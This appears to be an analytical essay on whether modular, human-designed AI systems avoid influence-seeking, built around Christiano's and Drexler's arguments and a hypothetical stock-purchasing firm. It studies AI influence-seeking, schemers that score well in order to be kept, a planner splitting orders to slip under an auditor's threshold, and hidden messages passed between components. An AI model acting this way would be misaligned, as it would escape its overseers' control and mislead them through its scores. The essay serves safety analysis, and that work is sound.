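# Whether modular, human-designed AI systems escape influence-seeking

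## Influence-seeking, end-to-end training and modular systems

In the literature on AI risk, influence-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps control over resources, decisions or people beyond what a system's assigned task needs. Examples would include a trading program that builds up reserves nobody asked for and a scheduling program that makes itself hard to switch off. The concern is mainly about machine learning, because a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from developers writing it line by line. A training procedure tries many variants and keeps those that score well, and the developers may never learn why those variants scored well.

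Engineers can also build an AI system from modules. They divide the job into bounded tasks, train or hand-write a separate component for each, and connect the components through interfaces, which are fixed formats for passing information, such as a table of numbers. The designers of a modular system know at least what each component is for and what information passes between components, so it is natural to hope that influence-seeking would have little room to develop there.

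In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, granted that avoiding end-to-end optimisation may help, but held that the concern about influence-seeking remains even without such optimisation. His two sentences on this, in the second part of the post, make sense only with the argument that precedes them and some idea of what end-to-end training is.

### Training the whole and training the parts

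*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to a system as a whole. The procedure runs the system, measures the error of the final result, and computes how a small change to each adjustable number in every part would alter that error. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly and together, in the direction that lowers the error. Every part must therefore be differentiable, which roughly means that small changes inside it change its output smoothly.

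*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) uses a driving example to contrast end-to-end and modular systems. In the end-to-end version, a single deep network turns sensor data into control commands. In the modular version, one module detects lanes, others make the high-level driving decisions, and people can state what each module's output means. The end-to-end version has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to supply correct answers for the intermediate steps.

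A simpler case is a hypothetical automated firm that buys stock for a chain of shops. It consists of five components, and no human buyer takes part in its daily routine.

| Component | What it does | What its makers score it on |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Turns past sales into a table of expected sales | Error against the sales that followed |
| Supplier rater | Turns delivery records into a grade for each supplier | Agreement with later deliveries |
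| Planner | Searches for a sequence of orders that keeps shelves full at low cost | Cost on simulated test problems |
| Message writer | Turns orders into letters to suppliers and answers their replies | Ratings from human readers |
| Auditor | Compares orders and letters with the budget and the rules, and can block them | Violations caught among planted cases |

Engineers wrote all the interfaces. The forecaster can hand over a table of expected sales and nothing else, and the planner can reach a supplier only through the message writer. For the forecaster and the planner, the difference between the two ways of training looks like this:

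```
End-to-end training
  sales history -> forecasting part -> ordering part -> order -> final cost
  final cost    -> one error signal -> adjusts both parts together

Separate training
  sales history -> forecaster -> [table] -> planner -> order -> final cost
  error against actual sales  -> adjusts the forecaster only
  cost on test problems       -> adjusts the planner only
```

When the two components are trained separately, neither is trained on the final cost. If the forecaster could make the firm richer by skewing its forecasts, that gain would have no effect on its training.

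Firms use both modular and end-to-end systems to buy stock. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) describes the traditional arrangement as "predict, then optimize": a forecasting system tuned for accuracy feeds a separate system that sets the orders. *ORPR* (2025) and *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) both describe this as common practice. However, *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) points out that training the two stages separately does not guarantee that a better forecast score means better decisions. A forecaster can lower its average error and still be wrong in the few weeks when running out of stock costs the most. Some large retailers have therefore turned to end-to-end systems. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* lists one in use at JD.com, a move towards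 them at Alibaba and successful experiments at Amazon.

The research organisation Ought generalised the point in *The spectrum* (2022), arguing that end-to-end training could almost always do better, at least by any one metric. Engineers start with a meaningful division of labour, track a global measure, and then let that measure adjust the parts, after which nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. The owners of a modular system therefore have to keep choosing modularity despite a constant incentive to give it up.

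A diagram of a system's components does not show whether the system is modular. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change and one that proposes moves and values. Training adjusts all three networks jointly for reward, so the prediction network need not contain anything that a person would recognise as a model of the game, even though the division into parts looks understandable. A modular system can also have a component with a clear role that is itself a large network trained end-to-end, which is how Ought reads the AI "services" proposed by the researcher Eric Drexler.

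### How influence-seeking could survive selection

Part I of Christiano's two-part post is about measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported crime in place of crime, and how optimisation makes the two diverge. Part II is about influence-seeking. Christiano gave control of the military as a central example of what he meant by "influence", which has little to do with persuasion or popularity. He gave this example in the comments, where he agreed with the researcher Carl Shulman's complaint that a press account had misread the term that way.

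The argument starts from patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. Because they tend to expand, such patterns can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. Machine learning could produce them because training runs through an enormous number of "policies", or ways of turning situations into actions, and keeps refining those that do well on a training objective. As the technology improves, some policies will contain a detailed understanding of the world and will adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals.

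At that point a policy that seeks influence will also score well. Developers deploy policies that score well and scrap the rest, so scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore cannot tell from the score whether a policy seeks influence or simply does the job.

A commenter, Erich Grunewald, said this sounded circular. If training selects behaviour for its effect on the objective, why should its effect on influence matter? Christiano answered with the example of a policy whose aim is to have paperclips in the very long run. If the policy is competent, it can work out that achieving a low training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) will serve that aim. It therefore achieves a low loss, and gradient descent may keep it. The aim survives because it leads to behaviour that training rewards, even though training does not reward the aim itself.

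Christiano writes that he does not know how often a search would find influence-seeking policies, and he gives a reason on each side. Very many goals would make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seekers may be common among the possible policies. On the other hand, training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so it may arrive at one that does roughly the right thing while influence-seeking is still too clumsy to improve the score. He doubts that this protection lasts, because once policies are sophisticated enough, a slight increase in influence-seeking would improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise "by default", and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even against a concerted effort to prevent it.

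These judgements about plausibility are not backed by any experiment or estimate. Jan Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour, so penalising computation would suppress some of it. This should work best for a small component with a fixed computation limit, such as the forecaster, and least well for a large general model. Richard Ngo, rereading the post a year or so later, found its examples of influence-seeking too vague to give him specific expectations and lowered his credence in the scenario. However, the passage he quoted describes the eventual collapse, in which automated systems fail one after another, and the step from scoring well to surviving selection does not depend on it.

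Christiano argues that influence-seeking is hard to remove because the obvious remedy encourages it. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for getting influence. He expects automated safeguards to face the same pressure.

### What the passage on design grants

*What failure looks like* says its concern "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training". It rests on people creating many patterns that capture sophisticated reasoning about the world, some of which may seek influence. That reasoning may occur inside a single computer or be spread over a whole economy of interacting agents. The trial and error that produces the patterns may be gradient descent, or it may be "explicit tweaking and optimization by engineers" who are trying to design a better automated company, of which the purchasing firm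 is a small example.

He writes that avoiding end-to-end optimisation "may help prevent the emergence of influence-seeking behaviors" because it improves people's understanding of the reasoning that emerges, and hence their control over it. But once influence-seeking exists, he expects "a messy distributed world" to give it more and more opportunities to grow.

The benefit Christiano concedes to modular systems depends on people understanding them, so a system that nobody understands any longer would lose it. He does not claim that separate training ends selection, and could hardly do so after counting engineers' tweaking as a form of it. He also asserts, without arguing for it, that gradient descent resembles tweaking. A critic could therefore reply that a team making forty changes a year, each for a stated reason, searches far less widely than an algorithm making millions.

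His worry is also limited to patterns that capture sophisticated reasoning about the world. A demand forecaster that fits curves to sales figures captures no such reasoning, so by itself it falls outside the argument. The planner might fall within it, as might the message writer if it is a large language model, or perhaps the whole firm, since he allows the reasoning to be spread out.

The sentence about spread refers to a "messy distributed world", which describes an economy full of interacting systems better than it describes five components joined by interfaces that engineers wrote and can read. One tidy firm may well give an influence-seeking pattern fewer opportunities than one large network would, but a thousand such firms that bargain with each other, copy each other's parts and share suppliers may give it more. Unless the modular system or its surroundings are messy in that sense,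 the passage does not support the claim that modularity fails to stop spread.

### Selection and reasoning from a goal

Influence-seeking can be produced by selection or by reasoning from a goal, a distinction that is clearer in the comment thread than in the post. In selection, variants arise partly by chance, some process keeps those that do well, and a pattern that increases its own influence is among the survivors. In reasoning from a goal, a system works out that money, access or freedom from interruption would help it achieve the goal, and takes steps to get them.

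In the purchasing firm, selection might involve engineers trying twenty versions of the message writer and keeping the one that wins the largest discounts. That version's letters also draw suppliers into long exclusive contracts, which give the firm power over them that nobody intended. This can happen without any component representing that outcome. Reasoning from a goal would more likely start in the planner. If its goal is to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost, it might find that a large cash reserve helps, and that orders just under the auditor's threshold go through faster.

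The commenter John Maxwell pointed to a program trained on a boat-racing game that collected power-ups endlessly without finishing the race. He argued that if the program had been seeking influence, it should have finished the race to win its developers' trust. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system "by virtue of selection within that process", with randomness at the lowest level, rather than about a specified goal that is best achieved through influence. The boat example may be relevant to specified goals, but it does not answer his main concern.

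Elsewhere in the thread, answering a broader question from Tobias Baumann about why AI should make old problems worse, Christiano characterised machine learning as largely a matter of two techniques: trying many things and doing more of what works, or considering many things and doing the one that a prediction favours. Both techniques fit the purchasing firm fairly well, and giving up end-to-end training does not remove either. The firm's engineers try changes to the message writer and keep what works, while the planner considers options and picks the one with the best predicted result.

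The two processes can also combine. In the paperclip case, a policy reasons its way to a good score and selection then keeps it. A more recent essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, defines a "cognitive pattern" as a computation within an AI that affects its actions. The pattern's influence is the degree to which the actions would differ without it. One way to measure this in a neural network, given in a footnote, is to disable the pattern and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities before and after. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The influence defined here is over the AI's own behaviour, but a pattern that controls a deployed system also controls whatever money and access that system has. The essay uses "influence-seeker" only for a pattern that chooses actions by how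 much they cause its own selection, and "schemer" for one that pursues selection as a means to something else. Christiano's paperclip policy is a schemer in this sense.

It is still unclear how much selection explains AI motivations. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) concedes that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection and deliberation, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". If so, a design that only limited selection would leave much of the problem unsolved.

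### Three answers

Suppose that after three years the purchasing firm has exclusive contracts with most suppliers in its region, has built up a far larger reserve than its orders require, and has become very hard for the shops to replace. What does its modular design have to do with these outcomes?

One answer is that a properly modular design prevents such an outcome. Ought comes closest to this view, under the heading "safety by construction". If people understand each component's role, and have reasons to expect it to fill that role that don't depend on how good the final results look, the system has no outcome measure to game. But the text claims less than the heading, saying only that "we may be able to avoid this failure mode", and Ought expects most real systems to mix both kinds of supervision. The purchasing firm already mixes them, since its makers judge the planner by cost and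 will certainly look at profits.

A sharper objection, from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is that judging a system by its process instead of its outcomes doesn't make a schemer less likely to survive, because a schemer will do whatever gets it selected under either test. This objection assumes a component that can work out how people are judging it, so it doesn't apply to the forecaster but may apply strongly to the message writer.

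Read plainly, Christiano's concession means that modularity only reduces influence-seeking: the firm would reach this position less often than a single network trained on profit, or its engineers would notice sooner. Because this claim is about frequency, one firm's behavior can neither establish nor refute it. Testing it requires comparing modular and end-to-end systems that do the same work equally well, since a modular system might seek less influence only because it is less capable.

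The remaining possibility is that modularity only moves the problem from the individual components to the whole system. Each component could pass its own tests, with accurate forecasts, polite letters and an auditor that catches every planted violation. The system could still accumulate exclusive contracts, because the engineers kept whichever configuration (the complete set of components, prompts, connections and settings) earned the most. An inspector who examined the components one at a time would find nothing wrong, and would have to look at how they work together and at the record of which configurations people kept.

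## How human-designed interfaces are supposed to keep influence-seeking out

Drexler (2019) made the fullest case for the modular side in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He starts from what AI companies already supply, such as translation, image recognition and search. He calls each of these a service, meaning a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had instead pictured a single agent that has goals, acts on the world and improves itself. Drexler argues that if developers can build a new service whenever someone needs one, the services together can do whatever a general agent could, so no single system has to be that agent.

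### Services in place of an agent

Drexler's recurring example is translation. A translation system takes text in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished. Translating better may require knowledge of chemistry, sport or history, but that knowledge does not extend the task beyond the text. Drexler relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis allows a brilliant system to have a small goal that is complete once the text is translated, although readers usually take it as a warning that such a system might have a terrible goal.

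He also puts limits on resources. When developers count computing cost against a system, any computation that does not help with the task lowers its score. Optimising a machine for one job removes its capacity for others, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Developers can set the penalty on computation far above the electricity bill if they want a leaner system. Stronger optimisation, usually thought to make AI more dangerous, then makes it safer, but only for tasks with limits in space, time and scope, and only where the score also penalises side effects.

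Developing a system is separate from using it. Training the purchasing firm's supplier rater takes large amounts of data and computation, but the rater itself can be fixed software that does not learn during use. Drexler compares such a system to an expert who could still solve hard problems while a drug kept them from forming long-term memories. Because the finished version does not change, people can test the same version they will later use.

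AI agents that plan and act in the world are then one product among others. Some clients will order them, but nobody has to build one to get highly capable AI.

Large language models have since cast doubt on part of this account. In 2019 Drexler expected different services to come from substantially distinct systems, but a single model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. After GPT-4, he kept the outline of his account, arguing that developers still fit general models to particular roles through further training and prompts, and that memory and communication between models remain optional. But he conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also noted that a language model can propose plans for world conquest if someone prompts it to.

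### Does a collection of services amount to one agent?

Drexler sees only a very weak case for the common objection that enough capable services, once connected, will behave as a single agent anyway. Part of that case rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Even a system that never acts meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once, since a single choice cannot be inconsistent with itself. The theorem also does not require the utility function to be broad or long-term.

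Several rational agents do not together form a single rational agent. There is no standard way to combine their utilities, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents leave everyone worse off than necessary. Some components may even have opposed tasks, as when one proposes actions and another criticises them. A client can also question one component about another. If we treated the purchasing firm as a single entity, we would miss that its owners can ask the auditor about the planner's orders.

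He applies this to a well-known example in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and it steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. He answers that biomedical research already consists of many different tasks, such as running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money and reviewing proposals, all subject to regulation and ethics rules. He finds it hard to imagine developers handing all of that to one generic system as a single task.

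These replies work well against the claim that a system of services must be an agent, but they are weaker against Christiano's claim, which doesn't require an agent. Drexler expects what he calls tropisms, system-level tendencies towards self-preservation, better technology and more resources that arise from local incentives. Software stays in use by being useful, and AI systems acquire resources by providing value, or by theft and fraud. He compares these tendencies to those of an economy and denies that they amount to a will. But an influence-seeking pattern spread over many components need not involve a will either. Drexler and Christiano therefore disagree less about whether such tendencies will exist than about how dangerous and how manageable they would be.

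The detailed engineering of a modular system could keep influence-seeking tendencies weak. The relevant features are separate scoring, narrow interfaces, the absence of memory and long horizons, and the ability to inspect and replace parts.

### Scoring each component on its own task

Credit assignment is the problem of determining which of a system's internal workings to strengthen when the system does well. End-to-end training assigns credit based on the whole system's performance, but a component trained separately is credited only for its own performance, so training doesn't reinforce it for effects further downstream.

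The supplier rater shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that a supplier delivers on time and *g* the grade that the rater gives it, both between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the next delivery is on time and 0 if it is late. If the makers score the rater on squared error, its expected error is

```
E[(g - y)^2] = (g - p)^2 + p(1 - p)
```

The last term does not depend on the grade, so training pushes *g* towards *p*. The firm's profit appears nowhere.

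Suppose the firm trains the rater on profit instead. The planner searches for orders and may not be differentiable, so the firm might have to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In this invented case, the firm has two suppliers. A large one with many customers is on time 90% of the time, and a small one that sells mainly to the firm is on time 80% of the time. Moving the orders to the small supplier costs the firm £2,000 a month in late deliveries, but the supplier comes to depend on the firm and accepts price cuts worth £5,000.

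| Grade for the small supplier | Who gets most orders | Expected squared error | Change in monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (accurate) | Large supplier | 0.1600 | None |
| 0.95 (inflated) | Small supplier | 0.1825 | +£3,000 |

Training the rater on accuracy corrects the inflated grade, but training it on profit strengthens the inflated grade because higher profits followed. This can happen even though nobody asked for a dependent supplier, and the rater doesn't need to represent dependence.

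Drexler draws the same contrast for advice. If developers optimise an adviser for the results its advice produces, the adviser does better by getting its advice accepted, by manipulation if necessary. If they instead optimise it for the results the advice would produce if accepted, manipulating the client does not help it. In the purchasing firm, the auditor's approval corresponds to the client's acceptance. Let *q* be the chance that an order passes the auditor and *v* its value if it passes.

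```
Scored on results:                    q x v
Scored on results if the order passes:    v
```

An openly described order worth £100 that passes 60% of the time scores 60 on results. The planner could split the same purchase into small orders that stay under the auditor's threshold. Extra delivery charges reduce the value to £90, but the orders pass 95% of the time, so they score 85.5. The split orders therefore score higher on results, but the open order scores higher, by 100 to 90, if the scoring assumes that the order passes.

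The second rule removes the reward for getting round the auditor, but makes the auditor more necessary, because a forbidden order that would earn £500 now scores highest however unlikely it is to pass. Drexler accepts that keeping out perverse options depends on how good the options and their assessment are. For planning in general, he would have AI propose options and people choose among them. The rule also requires the makers to estimate *v* for the order itself. If they instead average over the orders that passed, the planner can still gain by making bad orders fail and good ones pass.

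Separate scoring protects against influence-seeking only if the local score doesn't reward influence. The chatbot XiaoIce, which Drexler cites as a warning, was trained partly to engage people in supportive emotional relationships and to make conversations as long as possible. A component trained this way can gain influence over people without any signal from a larger system. The message writer has a milder version of this problem, since human readers may give high ratings to letters that flatter or pressure them.

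A component's output must also not affect the data used to test it. A supplier with a low grade gets fewer orders, lays off drivers and starts delivering late, which makes the low grade correct. If the firm compares versions of the rater by their accuracy in live use, it will favour versions whose grades influence suppliers in ways that make the grades come true. Training and testing on records from before the firm had a rater avoids this problem, but those records are old. Even if components are scored separately, the firm's engineers can still choose among finished raters by profit.

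### Narrow interfaces

An interface limits what enters and leaves a component. Drexler argues that people can know a good deal about the scope of a neural network's information even when nobody can read its internal workings. A fact absent from the network's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some facts it was not given, but no system could deduce an encyclopedia article from physics alone. The limit also holds across a chain of components, so the rater cannot pass the planner a fact that never reached the rater, whatever code the two might use.

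We can roughly estimate how much information each module can send out. Suppose the rater gives forty suppliers a grade from A to E each night. Each grade carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the whole list carries at most about 93 bits, fewer than twelve characters of plain text. The forecaster's table, with a four-digit number for each of 500 products, could carry about 6,600 bits, enough to hide a paragraph of 830 characters in the digits. The message writer produces free text, so its interface hardly limits how much it can send.

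A hidden message also needs a receiver that can decode it. Components trained separately have had no joint training in which to develop a code, whereas training them on a shared score would reinforce any code that raised it. Narrow interfaces therefore block hidden messages partly because the components are scored separately, and a firm that replaced local scores with a shared one would weaken its interfaces even if it didn't change them.

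Engineers also have to know what a model could infer from the permitted information. Delivery records contain only dates and quantities, but a good enough model might work out from them which suppliers always put the firm first and therefore probably depend on it. Better service also often requires wider interfaces. For example, a rater that could read suppliers' accounts would predict more of their failures. For translation, Drexler relies on training rather than restricted knowledge to keep the system to its task, and the message writer would need the same approach.

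Influence-seeking can pass through even a well-guarded interface in the kinds of output the interface is designed to allow. For example, a message-writing module could send suppliers exclusive contracts in the letters it is meant to write.

### No memory and no long horizon

Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. He calls this "instrumental convergence". Drexler points out that the argument concerns agents whose final goals are about the future. Gathering resources for later is a waste in a task that ends in a few seconds, and optimisation can remove it along with other waste.

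Suppose the firm loads a fresh copy of the rater each night, takes its grades and shuts it down. Making a supplier dependent and then exploiting the dependence takes months. No copy runs long enough to do both, and none has a record of what earlier copies did. Drexler argues that the same feature makes collusion between AI systems harder. Collusion is easier when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did last time, but fixed copies without memory make each decision in isolation.

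The scoring determines a planner's horizon, which is separate from its memory. A reserve that pays off in the third year adds to the planner's score if the test problems simulate five years of trading, but not if they simulate four weeks. Even a short horizon allows some attempts to gain control, since four weeks is long enough to buy up a supplier's whole stock before a busy season.

The larger gap is that information persists outside the components. The rater's grades affect the next day's orders, those orders affect later delivery records, and a later copy of the rater reads those records. Contracts also bind suppliers for months. The firm as a whole therefore has a memory even if every component starts fresh, and control over suppliers can build up in its contracts and databases even if no component planned it. Upgrades also carry experience forward. Drexler recommends pooling the experience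 of many copies of a system to train the next version, which makes good engineering sense but also means that the new version learns from a long history.

So the absence of memory is good protection against a long plan inside one component, and rather poor protection against slow accumulation around it.

### Inspecting and replacing parts

Because each component has a defined task, engineers can test it alone. They can run the rater on ten-year-old records, compare its grades with what the suppliers went on to do, and check whether its errors favour dependent suppliers. Drexler also lists tools that do not require anyone to understand the component's internal code. For example, engineers can train a second model to extract a particular kind of information from the component's internal values. If the second model can recover how much each supplier depends on the firm, the rater contains that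 information. If the second model fails, the rater probably does not contain it, provided the representation has not been deliberately made hard to read.

The requests components send each other are another source of evidence. In his example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery. If it called on services for synthesising nerve poisons, that should set off an alarm even if nobody could follow the system's reasoning.

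Being able to replace a component gives people another way to test it, and some leverage over it. The firm could swap its rater for a simple formula, such as the share of on-time deliveries over the past year. If the drift towards dependent suppliers stops, the rater was probably involved. If it continues, the engineers should look elsewhere. A component that the firm can replace in an afternoon is also unlikely to become indispensable, whereas one large network that does the buying, rating and writing might be very hard to remove.

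These safeguards work only if someone checks, knows what to look for, and can trust the test. A component that can recognise a test, as the message writer might, may behave differently outside it. Drexler's solution is to use many checkers with different training, information and roles, so that any one of them can expose a deception by the others. How well this works depends on how much the checkers differ. Testing components one at a time will also miss problems that arise only when they are combined.

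### The goal selected for and the goal pursued

In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader asked whether a system could keep seeking influence even if its assigned goal penalised this. Another replied that a system may not pursue the goal it is selected to score well on, so it might seek influence because its internal goal permits it. The second commenter thought this was part of what Christiano meant when he said that avoiding end-to-end optimisation may help by improving human understanding.

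Separate scoring does not answer this point. It changes the goal that training selects for, from profit to accurate grades, but a rater with some other goal could, like the paperclip policy, still grade accurately in order to stay in use. Inspection addresses the problem directly because it looks beyond the component's score for evidence of how the component works. Narrow interfaces and regular resets limit what such a goal could achieve if inspection missed it.

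Drexler also appeals to the pressure to save computation. He concedes that a system serving other systems might perform unknown tasks, but says they "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This still allows tasks that take little computation, and tasks that take a lot but improve the score. A policy that performs well by reasoning from a hidden goal is of the second kind, because the reasoning produces the performance. The pressure would then work against it only through the extra computation that such reasoning takes, so, like Kulveit's penalty on computation, it would protect a small rater better than a large general model.

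### Less likely to emerge, or unable to emerge

Drexler typically claims that advanced AI "need not" take the form of a dangerous agent, which a single safe design is enough to establish. He rejects the stronger claim that influence-seeking cannot emerge in any modular system, which would have to hold even for careless designs. Since services can be fully general, people could combine them into the kind of agent he wants to avoid. He treats the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a real concern, calls for more study of the conditions that prevent it, and sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. As an example of a bad design, he describes a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid to cause one.

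A designer can defensibly claim that a particular component cannot, or almost cannot, take a particular action. The rater cannot threaten a supplier, because it has no channel to any supplier. The forecaster cannot reveal a contract that never entered its data. Each claim covers only one component and one action, and it becomes weaker as the component becomes more capable or its interface wider. Few such claims are defensible for the planner and the message writer.

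He offers his service model both as a description of how developers worked in 2019 and as a recommendation that they continue. The model protects against influence-seeking only if developers keep working this way, and they may not if, as Richard Ngo has objected, modules that people specify turn out to be uncompetitive. The case for the model rests on argument and engineering practice, not on measurements.

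Four protections should still make influence-seeking rarer, since a pattern has to get past all of them. But they are not independent, so four protections that each fail one time in ten could all fail together more often than one time in ten thousand. An engineer at the purchasing firm might notice that the rater ignores prices, give it access to the accounts and past contracts, and start training it on yearly profit. That one change would replace the local score, widen the interface and lengthen the horizon, and it would probably look like an improvement by the firm's own figures.

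## How repeated redesign by engineers selects

An engineer might start training the supplier rater on profit without intending to make suppliers dependent. The firm keeps the change because its figures improve afterwards. Most engineering teams routinely work this way. They alter a system, measure the result and keep the alterations that score better. We can call this cycle a redesign loop. It selects the best-scoring of many versions of a system, as an optimisation algorithm does, even though nobody computes a gradient and every component can still be trained separately.

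Suppose the purchasing firm's engineers write twenty configurations each month. One gives the message writer a friendlier prompt, another loosens a budget rule in the auditor, and another raises the planner's penalty for late deliveries. The engineers try each configuration on a comparable group of shops and start the next month from the one that saved the most. Savings are a proxy score, a measured stand-in for what the owners want. The owners presumably want full shelves at a fair price for many years, but a month's savings are the same whether a discount came from better planning or from a supplier that can no longer afford to refuse.

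### Does engineering meet the conditions for selection?

Biologists usually give three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary in some trait, their offspring must inherit it, and the trait must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. In a redesign loop, the last condition becomes a correlation between the trait and the score. The relevant trait here is how much control over suppliers a configuration gains for the firm.

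Unlike random mutations, engineers' variants come from a fairly narrow range of ideas that somebody thought would help. They still vary in ways nobody intended, especially if the message writer is a large language model. A request for a warmer tone might produce letters that promise loyalty and ask for it in return. Narrow interfaces reduce this variation. The rater, for example, has no channel to suppliers, so the loop cannot favour raters that threaten them. Most of the relevant variation is therefore in the planner, the message writer, and the ways the components combine.

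Engineers can copy a configuration exactly, so inheritance is in one sense close to perfect. But a prompt that helped a system win exclusive contracts when paired with one planner may not do so with the next, and a firm that rebuilds its system from scratch every year doesn't pass its configurations on at all.

The correlation is the hardest to judge. Dependent suppliers accept price cuts, so control over suppliers may well correlate with higher savings, but luck in the monthly figures weakens the link. If control correlates at 0.14 with the savings a configuration would produce on average, and half the variance in a month's figures is luck, control correlates at only 0.1 with the measured score. The correlation could even be negative. If the firm has to pay suppliers to sign exclusive contracts and recovers the money only in the second year, a loop that compares monthly savings will select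 against those contracts.

### The best of twenty, thirty-six times

One measure of the loop's strength is the information in each choice. Picking one of *n* variants carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or 4.3 bits for twenty variants. Another is how far the winners differ, as a group, from ordinary variants. Language model developers use the same procedure under the name "best-of-*n* sampling", in which a model produces *n* answers and a scoring program keeps the highest-scoring one. The usual formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is

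```
ln(n) - (n - 1)/n   =   ln(20) - 19/20   =   2.05 nats
```

A divergence of 2.05 nats (about 2.96 bits) means a typical winner is nearly eight times as likely to come from the selection as from a single draw.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With twenty draws, the better answer is almost certain to be selected, but the true divergence is only 0.69 nats, and more draws can hardly raise it. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so unlikely that the draws rarely repeat. So if the engineers' twenty configurations are four ideas with small rewordings, the loop selects less strongly than the formula implies. The paper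 also proved that the best of *n* beats a fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is about 95% for twenty draws.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting it shifts any trait correlated with the score, such as control over suppliers, by an average of 1.87 standard deviations times the correlation.

```
one month:    0.1 x 1.87       =  0.19 standard deviations
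36 months:    36 x 0.1 x 1.87  =  6.7 standard deviations
```

The engineers would hardly notice the monthly shift. But only about one in a hundred billion of the original variants would be as extreme as the three-year total, so the firm would have had almost no chance of finding such a configuration in its first month. The total assumes that each month brings fresh variation of the same size, that each winner passes on its whole advantage, and that the correlation holds throughout. All three assumptions could easily fail over three years, for example because the firm runs out of suppliers to tie down. The table shows how much they affect the total.

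| Assumptions | Shift in control, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 20 variants a month for 36 months, all conditions hold | 6.7 |
| The same, but 5 variants a month | 4.2 |
| The same as the first row, but half of each month's gain carries over | 3.4 |
| The same as the first row, but a correlation of 0.01 | 0.67 |
| One choice among 720 variants, with no further rounds | 0.31 |

Most of the loop's effect comes from building each month on the previous month's winners. Testing all 720 variants at once, without building on the winners, reduces the effect by about 95%, while keeping the loop but testing a quarter as many variants reduces it by less than half.

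A rare pattern that a configuration either has or lacks needs a different calculation. If one variant in 1,000 contains an influence-seeking pattern, the probability that at least one of 720 variants contains it is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or 51%. To be selected, a configuration with the pattern must also win its month. If the pattern doesn't affect the score, such a configuration wins one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one wins in three years is about 3.5%. If the pattern adds one standard deviation to the score, the configuration wins about 23% of the time, and the three-year chance rises to about 15%.

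These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often influence-seeking patterns occur among engineers' variants, and a rate of one in 100,000 would reduce the 51% to 0.7%. The arithmetic does show that a weak correlation can produce a large shift without anybody wanting it, if the loop runs long enough under steady conditions.

### Compared with gradient training

Christiano treats gradient descent and engineers' tweaking as two forms of the same trial and error, but they differ greatly in scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made about 5.3 million attempts at questions over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the information from each attempt at roughly one bit, so the whole run supplied about 5.3 million bits. The purchasing firm's loop makes 36 updates in three years and supplies at most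 156 bits, less than a thirty-thousandth as much. Gradient training can also adjust every number in a network, and the leading models have more than a trillion of them, whereas an engineer edits a few prompts, thresholds and settings.

Even a small amount of information can have a large effect, however. Thinking Machines trained a language model with eight billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and calculated that the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training only about three million added parameters worked as well as training all eight billion. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, that reinforcement learning on language models keeps succeeding even though an attempt may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and yield a single bit. Reinforcement learning may work partly because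 these models can already do a great deal before it begins, so a small signal is enough to redirect them.

The same could be true of a configuration. The bits measure the choice between options, not what the options contain. Choosing between two finished purchasing strategies takes one bit, even if each strategy took a team six months to write. A loop can therefore have large effects when its variants come from capable people or contain capable models.

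But 156 bits cannot build an intricate strategy from scratch. If influence-seeking needs sophisticated machinery, such as a model of what the auditor looks for, that machinery has to come from the engineers or from a component that already contains it. Gradient training, by contrast, can develop such machinery gradually without anyone proposing it. This difference makes redesign by hand considerably safer than Christiano's comparison suggests, at least until a program takes over the redesign process and tests thousands of variants a day.

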